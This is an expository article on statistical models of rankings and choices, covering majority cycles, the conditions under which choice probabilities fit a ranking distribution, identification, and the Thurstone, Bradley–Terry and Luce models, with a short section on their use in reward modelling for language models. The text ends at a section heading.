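# Learning preferences from ranking and choice data: probability models over finite sets of options

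## Rankings, choices and pairwise probabilities

Preference learning is the branch of statistics and machine learning that infers what people prefer from the choices they make. Its data include the brand a shopper takes from a shelf, the order in which a voter ranks the candidates on a ballot, and the wine a taster names as the better of two. Psychologists, economists and statisticians have studied such data for about a century, and the companies that build language models now collect them too.

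Models of preference use probabilities because people's answers vary. Two tasters may disagree, and the same taster may answer differently a week later. In *Experimental Tests of a Stochastic Decision Theory*, Davidson and Marschak (1958) considered how a theorist could account for a person who reverses a choice. The theorist could call the reversal a mistake, but the theory would then describe ideal choices rather than actual ones. The theorist could also attribute it to indifference, but people would then be indifferent between almost all options. Davidson and Marschak preferred to build the probability of a choice into the theory from the start, as all the models in this field do.

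### Three options, one population

A ranking orders all the options from best to worst, with no ties. Three options, A, B and C, have six possible rankings, and n options have n!, the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n. The notation A≻B≻C means that A comes first, B second and C third.

A ranking distribution gives each ranking σ a nonnegative probability P(σ), and these probabilities sum to one. The last probability therefore follows from the others, so a distribution over rankings of n options has n! − 1 free parameters (Clémençon and Irurozki, 2026, *Beyond Kemeny Medians*). That is five for three options and 3,628,799 for ten.

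Now suppose that a population divides like this:

- 40% rank A≻B≻C
- 35% rank B≻C≻A
- 25% rank C≻A≻B

Nobody holds any of the other three rankings.

A menu S is whatever subset of the options is on offer. The choice probability p(x|S) is the probability that x is the pick from S. If people always take the option that stands highest in their ranking among those available, then

p(x|S) = the sum of P(σ) over all rankings σ that place x above every other member of S.

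On the full menu this is just the share of people who put each option first: 40% for A, 35% for B, 25% for C. The pairwise marginal p(i,j) is the probability that i stands above j, wherever the two of them sit in the ranking:

p(i,j) = the sum of P(σ) over all rankings σ that place i above j.

The pairwise probability p(i,j) equals the probability of choosing i from the two-item menu {i,j}, so p(i,j) + p(j,i) = 1. In the example, the 40% and 25% groups rank A above B, so p(A,B) is 65%. The 40% and 35% groups rank B above C, so p(B,C) is 75%. The 35% and 25% groups rank C above A, so p(C,A) is 60%.

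So a majority prefers A to B, a majority prefers B to C, and a majority prefers C to A. No single ranking agrees with all three majorities, although every individual ranks the options consistently. The cycle is possible because each majority is made up of different people. The majority that prefers C to A, for instance, combines those who rank B first with those who rank C first, and these two groups agree on little else. *Is Complexity the Problem?* (Si, 2026) gives the symmetrical version, with three groups of equal size and majorities of two thirds, and traces it to Condorcet in 1785.

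The cycle makes it hard to say which option this population prefers. A gets the most first choices, yet 60% of the same people would rather have C. If B goes out of stock, its 35% all move to C, which rises from last place with 25% to first with 60%. No fixed set of numerical scores, one per option, can give the winner of each pair the higher score, because A would have to score above B, B above C, and C above A.

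### What each kind of answer observes

Researchers usually observe answers rather than the ranking distribution itself. Each answer narrows the ranking behind it to a set of possible rankings. In probability terms, that set is the observed event.

| Answer | Rankings that fit it | Probability in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Prefers A to B | the three with A above B | 65% |
| Picks B from the full menu | the two with B first | 35% |
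| Names C as the worst | the two with C last | 40% |
| Ranks B≻C≻A | that one only | 35% |

A pair comparison is the least informative of these per question, and also the easiest to answer. A choice from a menu of k options is equivalent to k − 1 pair comparisons, all won by the chosen option, but it doesn't show how the other options are ordered. A full ranking of ten options determines the order of all 45 pairs. Partial rankings, in which people order only some of the options, fall between a single choice and a full ranking. Someone who lists a first and second choice out of ten leaves 40,320 rankings possible. All of this assumes that people use the same ranking whatever the form of the question, which could be false.

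Strict rankings do not allow ties, and experimenters have mostly dealt with this by requiring people to choose. Davidson and Marschak forced the choice because their theory needed P(a,b) and P(b,a) to sum to one. Had a subject refused, they were ready to "reject the subject, not the hypothesis", but none did. A gentler method is to record a tie as half a win for each option. Busa-Fekete, Hüllermeier and El Mesaoudi-Paul (2018), in *Preference-based Online Learning with Dueling Bandits*, observe that this is equivalent on average to tossing a coin for the winner.

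### Likelihood

Suppose that 100 people compare A with B and 65 choose A. The obvious estimate of p(A,B) is A's share of wins, 0.65, and Busa-Fekete and colleagues use this estimator. Maximum likelihood gives the same estimate and also applies to harder cases.

If each answer is independently A with the same unknown probability p, the probability of the observed sequence of 65 A's and 35 B's is p⁶⁵(1 − p)³⁵. This expression, viewed as a function of p with the data held fixed, is the likelihood of p. The maximum likelihood estimate is the value of p that makes it largest, which here is 0.65. The observed answers are about 97 times as probable at p = 0.65 as at p = 0.5. The likelihood measures how probable the observed answers are under each value of p, not how probable it is that the value is correct.

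The same method handles any mixture of data. The likelihood is the product of the probabilities of the observed answers, whether each answer is a comparison such as "A above B" or a complete ranking. In practice, statisticians maximise its logarithm, which turns the product into a sum. They can't simply maximise over all ranking distributions because there are too many unknowns. Clémençon and Irurozki note that n!, the number of possible rankings, is usually far larger than the number of rankings in a dataset, so the raw frequencies are a poor estimate of the distribution. With ten options and a thousand respondents, nearly every ranking has a frequency of zero.

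The usual remedy is a model with roughly n unknowns instead of n! − 1, but such a model can produce only some ranking distributions, and the true one may not be among them. For example, models that give each option a single score cannot produce the majority cycle above, however much data we fit them to. Clémençon and Irurozki argue more generally that the classical models are too limited when the rankings in a population differ a lot.

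### Different people, or one changeable person

So far the 40%, 35% and 25% have referred to groups of people. They could also describe one person who, on each occasion, ranks the options A≻B≻C with probability 0.40, B≻C≻A with probability 0.35 and C≻A≻B with probability 0.25, and answers according to that ranking. Every choice probability and pairwise marginal is the same under both interpretations.

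Chambers and Echenique (2016), in *Stochastic Choice*, set out both readings for economists. In the first, a population of people have stable preferences, and the observer sees only totals. The observer might know how many customers bought Italian wine in one shop and how many bought French cheese in another, but not whether they were the same customers. In the second, a single individual randomises, and the observer watches long enough to learn the probabilities.

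*A Law of Comparative Judgment*, the 1927 paper by Thurstone that founded the statistical treatment of comparisons, covered both. Thurstone started from one observer who judges the same pair many times, for example by repeatedly lifting two weights. He then extended the equation to a group in which each person judges each pair once, but he was less confident about this extension. He thought it safe for practical purposes provided that the group "is not split in some curious way with prejudices" about the specimens, a condition that the 40/35/25 population does not meet.

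The difference affects how the percentages should be used. If one judge's choices vary and B is picked over A 35% of the time, it may be sensible to average out the variation. But if 35% of people firmly prefer B, giving everyone A leaves those people with the option they like less.

Asking a person the same question twice can help show whether they have a fixed ranking or draw a new one for every question. A person with a fixed ranking always gives the same answer, while someone who redraws gives two different answers on A against B about 46% of the time. Asking one person about all three pairs also helps, because only someone who redraws can give cyclic answers, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. They do so about 33% of the time.

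Most datasets contain neither check. They hold one answer per person per question, often with no record of who gave it, and then the distinction cannot be made. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) proved this for anonymous forced choices between two options. A 50–50 split appears if everyone is a coin-tosser on the question, if half the people firmly want each option, or if nobody has a preference and the forced choice made them all guess. The three situations produce identical data, so no test on those data can tell any two of them apart better than chance, however large the sample.

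This problem arises in real data. Si discusses an experiment on snack foods in which people chose KitKat over M&M's 84% of the time and M&M's over fruit snacks 58% of the time. If all three sat on one scale of desirability, KitKat should beat fruit snacks more often than it beats M&M's, but it won only 61% of the time. One explanation is that chocolate and fruit are hard to compare, so people waver. But Si shows that a population of people who never waver also fits the figures exactly: 58% rank KitKat, M&M's, fruit; 3% KitKat, fruit, M&M's; 23% fruit, KitKat, M&M's; and 16% fruit, M&M's, KitKat. Si's statistical tests favour this second explanation, that people differ in their rankings, but the three percentages alone are consistent with both.

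Aggregate choice data may not reveal whether individuals have rankings at all. *Irrational Random Utility Models* (2024) gives the example of a restaurant where half the diners rank chicken first, then steak, then frogs' legs, and the other half rank steak first, then chicken, then frogs' legs. The restaurant sells equal amounts of chicken and steak, whether or not frogs' legs are on the menu. It would sell the same amounts if half the diners ordered chicken from the full menu but switched to steak when frogs' legs were unavailable, and the other half did the opposite. No ranking can produce either of these patterns. This ambiguity arises only when preferences in the population with rankings are sufficiently uncorrelated.

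### A short history

Thurstone, a psychologist in Chicago, published his law in 1927. It gives each item a position on a scale, with random fluctuations around it that follow the bell curve. At almost the same time, the mathematician Ernst Zermelo wanted to rate chess players in tournaments where not everyone had met everyone else. Glickman's *Introductory note to 1928* recounts how Zermelo's paper, which later writers date to 1928 or 1929, gave each player a strength, made the chance of winning that player's share of the two strengths combined, and fitted the strengths by what is now called maximum likelihood. Little followed until 1952, when Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry independently rediscovered Zermelo's formula, which took their name. In 1957 Colin Mallows proposed a model of whole rankings, in which a ranking becomes less probable the further it lies from a central one. Duncan Luce's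 choice axiom of 1959 led to a formula for menus of any size. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) shows that this formula reduces to Bradley and Terry's for menus of two. Block and Marschak's *Random Orderings and Stochastic Theories of Response*, a 1959 discussion paper printed in 1960, connected choice probabilities with random rankings. Robin Plackett's paper of 1975 gave its name, with Luce's, to the model that builds a full ranking by repeated choice of the best remaining option. The Elo chess ratings that the United States adopted in the early 1960s also rest on Zermelo's model, though the players using them did not know it.

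### Why AI developers use it

Developers of language models adopted these methods because nobody can write down in advance a formula for a good answer. *Machine Learning from Human Preferences* (Truong, Haupt and Koyejo, 2025) describes the alternative of learning the goal from human feedback instead of specifying it. Comparisons suit this purpose because people often find it much easier to say which of two things is better than to put a number on quality.

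In the standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), annotators read two responses to the same request and mark the one they prefer. A reward model, usually a neural network that gives each response a score, is trained to predict those choices, and the developers then train the language model to produce responses that score well. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) points out that this method assumes that annotators have preferences about the responses, that the task captures them, and that pooling the answers recovers the truth when annotators disagree. The data don't distinguish a guess by an annotator who has no preference from a firmly held preference.

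The method inherits the old ambiguity between error and disagreement. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey, notes that the usual preference model assigns all annotators the same underlying preferences, so it makes no difference who supplied a label. In effect, the model treats them all as Thurstone's single observer, repeatedly comparing the same two weights. If 65% of annotators prefer one response and 35% the other, the reward model learns the same modest difference in score whether the 35% were careless or wanted something else.

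## When observed probabilities can come from a distribution over rankings

A ranking distribution determines every pairwise marginal and every choice probability, but an observed table of probabilities may fit many ranking distributions, exactly one, or none. If none fits, the answers could not have come from a population in which each person has a consistent ranking, however much people disagreed with one another.

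Economists usually frame the question in terms of random utility models, in which each option gets a random value on each occasion and the person chooses the option with the highest value. The values may depend on each other in any way, as long as ties have probability zero. Block and Marschak showed that on a finite set such a model is equivalent to a distribution over rankings. Sorting the options by value turns each draw of values into a ranking. Conversely, giving the top option in a drawn ranking of n options the value n, the next n − 1, and so on produces the same choices as the ranking. Testing random utility in general therefore means testing whether some distribution over rankings fits.

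### The triangle inequality

Take three options and three statements about them: i is above j, j is above k, and k is above i. No ranking makes all three true, because that would be a circle. Every ranking satisfies at most two of them, so for any ranking distribution

p(i,j) + p(j,k) + p(k,i) ≤ 2.

The 40/35/25 population reaches this limit, with 65% + 75% + 60% = 200%, because each of its three rankings satisfies two of the statements. If each option beat the next one in the cycle 70% of the time, the total would be 210%, which no distribution over rankings could produce. Reversing the cycle gives a second inequality, which is equivalent to requiring the original sum to be at least 100%.

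The inequality can also be written as p(i,k) ≥ p(i,j) + p(j,k) − 1. If 90% of people prefer A to B and 90% prefer B to C, at least 80% must hold both preferences and therefore prefer A to C.

For three options, these conditions are also sufficient. Each table consists of three probabilities, p(A,B), p(B,C) and p(C,A), so it can be drawn as a point in a cube. Six of the cube's eight corners correspond to the six rankings, and the other two correspond to the two cycles. A ranking distribution is a weighted average of rankings, so the attainable tables are the weighted averages of the six ranking corners. The two triangle inequalities cut off the cyclic corners and leave exactly the attainable tables. The pieces cut off make up a third of the cube's volume.

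With more options, the set of attainable tables is called the linear ordering polytope, a polytope being a flat-sided solid in any number of dimensions. It has a corner for each ranking, and its dimension is the number of pairs. Davis-Stober, Doignon and colleagues (2017), in *Extended Formulations for Order Polytopes through Network Flows*, explain that a table of pairwise probabilities comes from some ranking distribution exactly when its point lies in this solid. Each flat side, or facet, corresponds to one inequality that a complete test cannot leave out. Doignon and Rexhep (2015), in *Primary Facets of Order Polytopes*, collected the known counts:

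| Options | Rankings | Inequalities needed |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 8 |
| 4 | 24 | 20 |
| 5 | 120 | 40 |
| 6 | 720 | 910 |
| 7 | 5,040 | 87,472 |
| 8 | 40,320 | at least 488,602,996 |

For five options, the 40 inequalities consist of 20 that keep each probability between 0 and 1 and 20 triangle inequalities. Dridi proved in 1980 that these two kinds are sufficient for up to five options, but not for six or more. With six options, they make up only 70 of the 910 inequalities.

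An example shows what they miss. Call the six options U, V, W, X, Y and Z, and suppose that

- U beats X half the time and never beats Y or Z
- V beats Y half the time and never beats X or Z
- W beats Z half the time and never beats X or Y

All the remaining pairs are 50–50. This table satisfies every triangle inequality, but no distribution over rankings can produce it. X is always above V and Y is always above U, so a ranking with both U above X and V above Y would have to run U≻X≻V≻Y≻U, which is a circle. The same argument applies to the other combinations, so a ranking can contain at most one of "U above X", "V above Y" and "W above Z". Their probabilities therefore can't add up to more than 100%, but the table gives each one 50%, for a total of 150%.

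Nobody expects a manageable list of inequalities for every number of options, because it would let computers quickly find the ranking that disagrees with a given collection of rankings on the fewest pairs. This problem is NP-hard, meaning that an efficient method for it would also solve a huge class of problems for which no efficient method is known. As Doignon and Rexhep explain, it is equivalent to minimising a weighted sum of pairwise probabilities over the linear ordering polytope, which computers can do quickly when they have a short list of inequalities. If the list grew only polynomially with the number of options, P would equal NP, which most computer scientists doubt. This argument doesn't rule out a very long list with an orderly pattern.

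### Stochastic transitivity

Psychologists have more often tested pairwise data for stochastic transitivity, which comes in several strengths. Suppose that i beats j at least half the time and j beats k at least half the time.

- **Weak** stochastic transitivity requires i to beat k at least half the time.
- **Moderate** stochastic transitivity requires p(i,k) to be at least the smaller of p(i,j) and p(j,k).
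- **Strong** stochastic transitivity requires p(i,k) to be at least the larger of the two.

The snack data from the first section show 84% and 58% for the two steps and 61% for KitKat over fruit snacks. They violate the strong condition but satisfy the other two.

A population of rational people can violate weak stochastic transitivity, because majority preferences can form a cycle. Condorcet's symmetrical cycle, with majorities of two thirds, breaks weak transitivity, but its triangle sum is exactly 2, which the triangle inequality allows. Si pairs this case with its opposite, in which A beats B 90% of the time, B beats C 90% of the time, and A beats C only 60% of the time. Weak transitivity holds here, but the triangle sum is 0.9 + 0.9 + 0.4 = 2.2, above the limit of 2. One person who finds A and C hard to compare could produce these figures, but a population of people with fixed rankings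 could not, because at least 80% of them would have to prefer A to C.

So neither condition implies the other. For three options, weak transitivity rules out a quarter of the cube of conceivable tables and the triangle inequalities rule out a third. Si made the comparison for up to five options and found each time that requiring a distribution over rankings is more restrictive than requiring weak transitivity. The model is therefore easier to refute than the condition that is supposed to describe a single decision-maker, even though it permits any amount of disagreement.

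Moderate and strong transitivity each imply the triangle inequality. If i beats j and j beats k, each at least half the time, moderate transitivity makes p(i,j) + p(j,k) − p(i,k) no greater than the larger of the first two probabilities, which is at most 1. The triangle inequality is sufficient for five or fewer options, so any table of that size that satisfies either transitivity condition comes from some ranking distribution.

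### Choices from every menu

Choices from larger menus must also satisfy regularity, which means that adding an option to a menu never raises the probability of choosing an option that was already there. That is, p(x|S) ≥ p(x|T) whenever T contains all of S. Any distribution over rankings has this property because anyone who ranks x above everything else in T also ranks it above everything else in S.

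With three options, regularity is all that a ranking distribution requires. With four it isn't enough. Suppose that the choices from A, B, C and D are as follows:

- From the full menu, 10% choose A and 30% choose each of the others.
- When one of A's rivals is missing, 40% choose A and 30% choose each of the other two.
- From B, C and D, a third choose each.
- Every pair is 50–50.

No option's share rises when a menu grows, so regularity holds. But removing B from the full menu raises A's share from 10% to 40%, so 30% of people must rank B first and A second. By the same reasoning, 30% rank C first and A second, and 30% rank D first and A second. The last two groups prefer A to B, as do the 10% who rank A first, so at least 70% should choose A over B, but only 50% do.

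Block–Marschak polynomials do this kind of accounting for every option and menu. For an option x in a menu S, the polynomial is

q(x,S) = the sum, over all menus T that contain S, of (−1)^(|T| − |S|) p(x|T),

where |T| is the number of options in T. If the choices come from a ranking distribution, q(x,S) is the probability that every option outside S is above x and every other option in S is below it. Turansick (2021), in *Identification in the Random Utility Model*, gives this reading. In the four-option example, q(A,{A,B}) is 0.5 − 0.4 − 0.4 + 0.1 = −0.2, and a probability cannot be negative.

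For three options x, y and z there are three kinds of polynomial:

q(x,{x,y,z}) = p(x|{x,y,z}), the probability that x is first

q(x,{x,y}) = p(x|{x,y}) − p(x|{x,y,z}), the probability that z is first and x second

q(x,{x}) = 1 − p(x|{x,y}) − p(x|{x,z}) + p(x|{x,y,z}), the probability that x is last

In the 40/35/25 population, people choose A from the full menu 40% of the time, over B 65% of the time and over C 40% of the time. The probability that C is first and A second is therefore 0.65 − 0.40 = 0.25, and the probability that A is last is 1 − 0.65 − 0.40 + 0.40 = 0.35. All twelve values are:

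| Option | First | Second | Last |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 25% behind C, 0% behind B | 35% |
| B | 35% | 40% behind A, 0% behind C | 25% |
| C | 25% | 35% behind B, 0% behind A | 40% |

With three options, knowing which is first and which is second determines the whole ranking, so the middle column shows that 40% of the population has the ranking A≻B≻C, 35% has B≻C≻A and 25% has C≻A≻B.

Jean-Claude Falmagne proved the general result in 1978 that, if the choice probabilities from every menu are known, some ranking distribution produces them if and only if every Block–Marschak polynomial is non-negative. Papers differ on what Block and Marschak had already proved. *Frame-dependent Random Utility* (2025) credits them with necessity, while *Adjacencies on random ordering polytopes and flow polytopes* (Doignon and Saito, 2022) credits them only with the case where S has two options.

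The condition is necessary because the polynomials are probabilities whenever a ranking distribution exists. For sufficiency, Doignon and Saito retell a proof that Samuel Fiorini published in 2004. The proof uses a network with a node for every set of options. A route starts at the full set, drops one option at each step and ends at the empty set. Each route corresponds to one ranking, with the options dropped in order from best to worst. The step that drops x from S has weight q(x,S). Because the choice probabilities from each menu sum to one, the total weight entering each intermediate node equals the total weight leaving it.

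If no weight is negative, we can split the flow into complete routes. In each round, we pick a route whose weights are all positive, assign its ranking the smallest of those weights, and subtract that amount from every step of the route. This reduces at least one step's weight to zero, so the process ends. The assigned amounts form a distribution over rankings with the required choice probabilities.

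### When some menus or options are missing

Applying Falmagne's theorem requires data from every menu, and ten options form 1,013 menus with at least two items. Computing q(x,S) requires the share of x in S and in every larger menu that contains S, so a few missing menus can prevent us from calculating many of the polynomials.

One remedy is to treat the missing probabilities as unknowns and check whether any values would make all the polynomials non-negative. Pairwise data are a special case, in which every menu of three or more is missing. Davis-Stober and colleagues used the network in this way, treating its flows as unknowns so that they didn't have to list the facets of the linear ordering polytope. For eight options, the network has 1,024 steps, each with one non-negativity condition, while the polytope has at least 488 million facets.

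The number of steps is n × 2^(n−1), which still more than doubles with each new option, and the general problem of deciding whether a ranking distribution fits remains NP-hard. But computers can now handle more options. In *Alternative Computational Formulations for Testing Discrete-Choice Random Utility Models*, Chang, Saito and Zhu (2026) tested a dataset with 25 options in about 25 minutes, compared with 57 hours for the best earlier method. Their most efficient algorithm handles up to 35 options on a desktop computer with 32 gigabytes of graphics memory.

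Sometimes an analyst knows the menus but not the shares of certain options. In *Axiomatization of Random Utility Model with Unobservable Alternatives*, Kono, Saito and Sandroni (2023) give the example of an analyst who can estimate bus and train use from the companies' revenues but doesn't know how many people walk and how many drive. They proved that the known shares can then come from a distribution over rankings only if the polynomials that the analyst can calculate are non-negative and the flows also balance.

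For instance, suppose that 30% of people take the bus and 20% take the train when all four means of transport are available, and that 55% take the bus when there is no train. These figures cannot come from a distribution over rankings, because the bus gains 25 percentage points but only the 20% who would have taken the train have a reason to switch. Yet every polynomial that the analyst can calculate from the figures is non-negative. Researchers often merge all the unobserved options into a single "outside option", and Kono and colleagues show that they can miss some of the balance conditions by doing so.

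The transport example also assumes that people in places without a train have the same preferences as everyone else. If people who like trains move close to stations, this assumption is false, and the choice probabilities from different menus describe different populations. *Random Utility Model with Endogenously Assigned Menus* (2026) drops the assumption and examines what can still be inferred. This depends on how many people saw each menu, which the standard theory ignores. If 10% of a population see a menu and 80% of them choose A, then at least 8% of the whole population would choose A from that menu. Anywhere from none to all of the other 90% might also choose A, so the true share is between 8% and 98%. Choices from other menus can narrow that range.

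### What the probabilities leave hidden

Even when a distribution over rankings fits the observed probabilities, it may not be the only one that does. Suppose one population is spread evenly over all six rankings of A, B and C, while in another, half the people hold A≻B≻C and the other half C≻B≻A. Every pairwise probability is 50% in both, so pair comparisons cannot distinguish the populations, however many people answer. Yet each option is the favourite of a third of the people in the first population, while B is nobody's favourite in the second, so removing it from the full menu there would not change anyone's choice.

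A menu of k options supplies k − 1 independent probabilities, since the shares sum to one. With four options there are six pairs, four menus of three and one menu of four, which supply 6 + 8 + 3 = 17 independent probabilities. A distribution over the 24 rankings has 23 free parameters, so the choice probabilities generally don't determine it uniquely.

| Options | Ranking distribution | Choices from all menus | Pairs only |
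|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| 4 | 23 | 17 | 6 |
| 5 | 119 | 49 | 10 |
| 10 | 3,628,799 | 4,097 | 45 |

Some tables of pairwise probabilities still come from only one distribution over rankings. The table for the 40/35/25 population is an example, because its triangle sum is exactly 2. The sum reaches 2 only if every ranking in the population satisfies two of the three statements. Only three rankings do, and the pairwise probabilities determine their shares.

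Choices from all the menus always identify the ranking distribution when there are three options, but generally don't when there are four or more. *Identifying Restrictions on the Random Utility Model* (Caradonna and Turansick, 2024) illustrates this with an example that Peter Fishburn devised in 1998, restated here with fruit. In one population, half the people rank apple≻banana≻cherries≻dragonfruit and half rank banana≻apple≻dragonfruit≻cherries. In the other, half rank apple≻banana≻dragonfruit≻cherries and half rank banana≻apple≻cherries≻dragonfruit. The two populations have no ranking in common, yet they choose each fruit in the same proportion from every menu.

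The two populations differ in how two preferences are linked, which separate totals for each menu cannot reveal. In the first population, the people who prefer apples to bananas also prefer cherries to dragonfruit, while in the second they prefer dragonfruit to cherries. When a menu contains an apple or a banana, everyone chooses one of those, so the totals give no information about cherries against dragonfruit. Asking the same person to choose from both pairs would reveal the link.

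Caradonna and Turansick proved that all the ambiguity is of this kind. If two ranking distributions give the same choice probabilities on every menu, a finite series of exchanges turns one into the other. Each exchange swaps the lower parts of two rankings that have the same set of options at the top, for some share of the population. A distribution is therefore the only one consistent with its choice probabilities unless it gives weight to two rankings that share a top set and order both that set and the remaining options differently. Turansick showed that the same condition determines whether we can tell from the choice probabilities which rankings are present. With four or more options, a distribution that gives weight to every ranking is never the only one consistent with its choice probabilities.

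Extra assumptions can restore uniqueness. If the options are lotteries and everyone follows expected utility theory, weighing each prize by its probability, the choice probabilities identify the distribution of preferences. *On the (Non-)Uniqueness of Random Non-Expected Utility* (2026) extends this result to people who give extra weight to disappointing outcomes, but the result fails for broader families of preferences. For ordinary finite sets of options, a model can obtain uniqueness by ruling out some rankings in advance. However, Chambers and Turansick proved in *The limits of identification in discrete choice* that the fraction of rankings such a model can allow falls rapidly towards zero as the number of options grows.

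Luce's model instead gives every ranking a positive probability and makes all n! probabilities depend on one number per option, so those numbers are easy to identify from choice data. Turansick objects that this simplicity leads to predictions about behaviour that real choices do not match.

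## Scores with random noise: Thurstone, Bradley–Terry and Plackett–Luce

The most common random utility models are far more restrictive than the general form. Each option i has a fixed score u(i). Whenever someone chooses from a menu, the model adds random noise to each option's score, and the option with the highest total is chosen. The noise terms are independent and have the same distribution for every option.

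Once we pick a noise distribution, the n scores determine the probability of every choice and every ranking. The models in this family differ only in this distribution.

### Gaussian noise

Thurstone took the noise to follow the bell curve, or Gaussian distribution. The 1927 paper treats five cases, and the simplest, Case V, gives every option noise with the same spread. If that spread is a standard deviation of 1, the difference between two noise terms is also Gaussian, with standard deviation √2. Option i beats j when its lead in score is bigger than any advantage that the noise gives to j, so

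p(i,j) = Φ((u(i) − u(j))/√2),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is below x. Two options with equal scores each win half the time. A lead of 1 in score gives a win rate of 76%. Larger menus have no comparably simple formula, and computers have to work out the probabilities numerically.

Case V does not require full independence. If the noise in every total includes a shared component, that component cancels when we compare totals. However, correlations that differ from pair to pair change the choices, and we return to them in a later section on populations that disagree.

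Thurstone chose the Gaussian curve provisionally. He wrote that "triangular and other forms of distribution might be tried" and that finding the right one would be a fundamental discovery for psychological measurement.

### Gumbel noise

The alternative that became standard is the Gumbel distribution, also called the double exponential. The probability that a Gumbel noise term is below x is

F(x) = exp(−e^(−x)).

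The Gumbel distribution's curve looks like a bell with a longer tail on the right. It often describes the largest of many random quantities, much as the Gaussian describes their average. Hamilton and colleagues describe a psychological argument from 1967 that uses this fact. Suppose a sensation results from many small stimuli. If its strength is their average, we get Thurstone's model, and if its strength is their maximum, we usually get Gumbel noise.

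To find the choice probabilities, write w(i) = exp(u(i)) for the worth of option i. The probability that the total for i is below t is F(t − u(i)), which simplifies to exp(−w(i)e^(−t)). Option i wins with a total of t if every other total on the menu is below t. Multiplying the density of i's total at t by those probabilities gives

w(i) e^(−t) exp(−W e^(−t)),

where W is the sum of the worths of all the options on the menu, including i. This expression is w(i)/W times the derivative of exp(−W e^(−t)), which rises from 0 to 1 as t runs from minus infinity to infinity. Integrating over all t therefore gives

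p(i|S) = w(i)/W.

This is the Luce model: each option's share of the choices is its share of the total worth. For a menu of two it becomes the Bradley–Terry model,

p(i,j) = w(i)/(w(i) + w(j)) = 1/(1 + exp(−(u(i) − u(j)))).

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the difference in scores, because the difference between two independent Gumbel terms has a logistic distribution. The logistic curve is so close to the Gaussian one that the two models are hard to tell apart. Suppose A beats B 75% of the time and B beats C 75% of the time. Bradley–Terry implies that A beats C 90% of the time, and Thurstone's model implies 91.1%. Even if we knew the first two rates exactly, we would need about 2,800 comparisons of A with C for that gap to equal two standard errors.

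### Luce's choice axiom

Luce reached the same formula without any noise, from an assumption about choice probabilities alone. Let S be a smaller menu contained in T, and let p(S|T) be the probability that the pick from T is one of the options in S. As Marden (2017), in *Notes on Statistical Models for Ranking Data*, sets it out, the axiom has two parts:

- If no choice between two options in T is certain, then p(i|T) = p(i|S) × p(S|T) for every i in S.
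- If someone never chooses a over some other option in T, then removing a from T leaves the probabilities of the remaining options unchanged.

The first part means that choosing from T works like choosing in two stages. In Marden's example, the probability that Coke is the favourite among Coke, Pepsi, 7-Up and Sprite equals the probability that the favourite is a cola, times the probability that Coke is preferred to Pepsi.

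The proportional rule follows in one step. Take T to be the full set of options and define the worth w(i) as p(i|T). Then p(S|T) is the sum of the worths in S, and dividing by it gives

p(i|S) = w(i) / (the sum of w(k) over all k in S).

When we divide the probabilities of two options on the same menu, the denominators cancel, leaving p(i|S)/p(j|S) = w(i)/w(j), which doesn't depend on S. This property is called independence of irrelevant alternatives. For example, the odds between Coke and Pepsi stay the same whatever else the shop sells. Conversely, if the odds between every two options are the same on all menus, the shares on each menu must be proportional to the shares on the full one, so the axiom holds. Real choices often violate this condition, especially when some options resemble each other, as a later section describes.

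### What Yellott proved

Gumbel noise leads to Luce's axiom, but some other noise might have done so too. Yellott (1977), in *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment*, settled when it can. The theorem concerns models in which the noise terms are independent draws from one distribution F, and in which the difference between two draws has a continuous, strictly increasing distribution function over the whole number line. Suppose that there are at least three options and that people choose from every menu of two or more. Then the model is equivalent to Luce's axiom if and only if

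F(x) = exp(−e^(−(ax + b))) for some constant b and some a > 0.

"Equivalent" means that any set of scores gives choice probabilities that satisfy the axiom, and that any choice probabilities between 0 and 1 that satisfy it come from some set of scores. The constants a and b only change the unit and the zero point of the noise, so by the theorem the noise must have a Gumbel distribution.

The condition about menus is essential because, with pair comparisons alone, Gumbel noise is not the only kind that makes the model equivalent to Bradley–Terry. The two are equivalent whenever the difference between two noise terms is logistic. The simplest alternative is Gumbel noise with its sign reversed, so that the long tail is on the left. Reversing the sign of both terms only reverses the sign of their difference, which is still logistic because the logistic distribution is symmetric. Other alternatives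 are more complicated, including one from 1964 that takes at least a page to write down and that Yellott considers an unappealing basis for a theory of choice.

Gaussian noise is an exception. Harald Cramér proved in 1936 that if the difference between two independent terms is Gaussian, both terms must be Gaussian. Exact pairwise probabilities for every possible set of scores would therefore be enough to confirm Thurstone's noise distribution within this family, although this had not been proved when he proposed his model in 1927.

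Yellott also conjectured that choices from all menus of three options would always determine the type of noise. Yellott later refuted this in a note with two different distributions that give identical choice probabilities for three options. This does not affect the result about Gumbel noise.

Different models can fit the same pair comparisons well, as an example from the study of animal behaviour shows. In 1969 Richard Dawkins proposed that each option has a threshold, lower for better-liked options, and that an animal's excitation varies at random. If the excitation exceeds only one threshold, the animal picks that option. If it exceeds both, the animal picks at random, and if it exceeds neither, the excitation is drawn again. Yellott showed that, for pairs, this is equivalent to a score model with exponentially distributed noise. In the earlier example, where A is chosen over B and B over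 C 75% of the time, the model puts A over C 87.5% of the time. Dawkins's model, Thurstone's and Luce's all fitted his extensive pair data very well.

With three options, no score model of this kind can reproduce the threshold model. In the threshold model, the animal chooses the least-liked option only if the excitation exceeds all three thresholds and the random pick then falls on that option, so the probability of choosing it doesn't depend on how much the animal likes the middle option. In a score model, raising the middle option's score always makes the animal choose the least-liked option less often.

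Yellott gave another justification for Gumbel noise, using an assumption weaker than Luce's axiom. If someone is offered one cup of coffee, one cup of tea and one glass of milk, and then ten identical servings of each, it seems reasonable that the probability of choosing coffee should stay the same. If every serving gets its own noise, the best of the ten coffees has the highest of ten totals of score plus noise. With Gumbel noise, that maximum again has a Gumbel distribution, shifted up by log 10. Every drink gets the same shift, so the choice probabilities don't change. With Gaussian noise, the maximum of ten totals varies less than a single total, so the favourite drink would win more often. Within the family of score models, only Gumbel noise keeps the choice probabilities constant for all scores and any number of servings. The argument assumes that the noise is independent across ten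 identical coffees, which is questionable, since someone who fancies coffee today presumably fancies all ten cups.

### Repeated choice: the Plackett–Luce model

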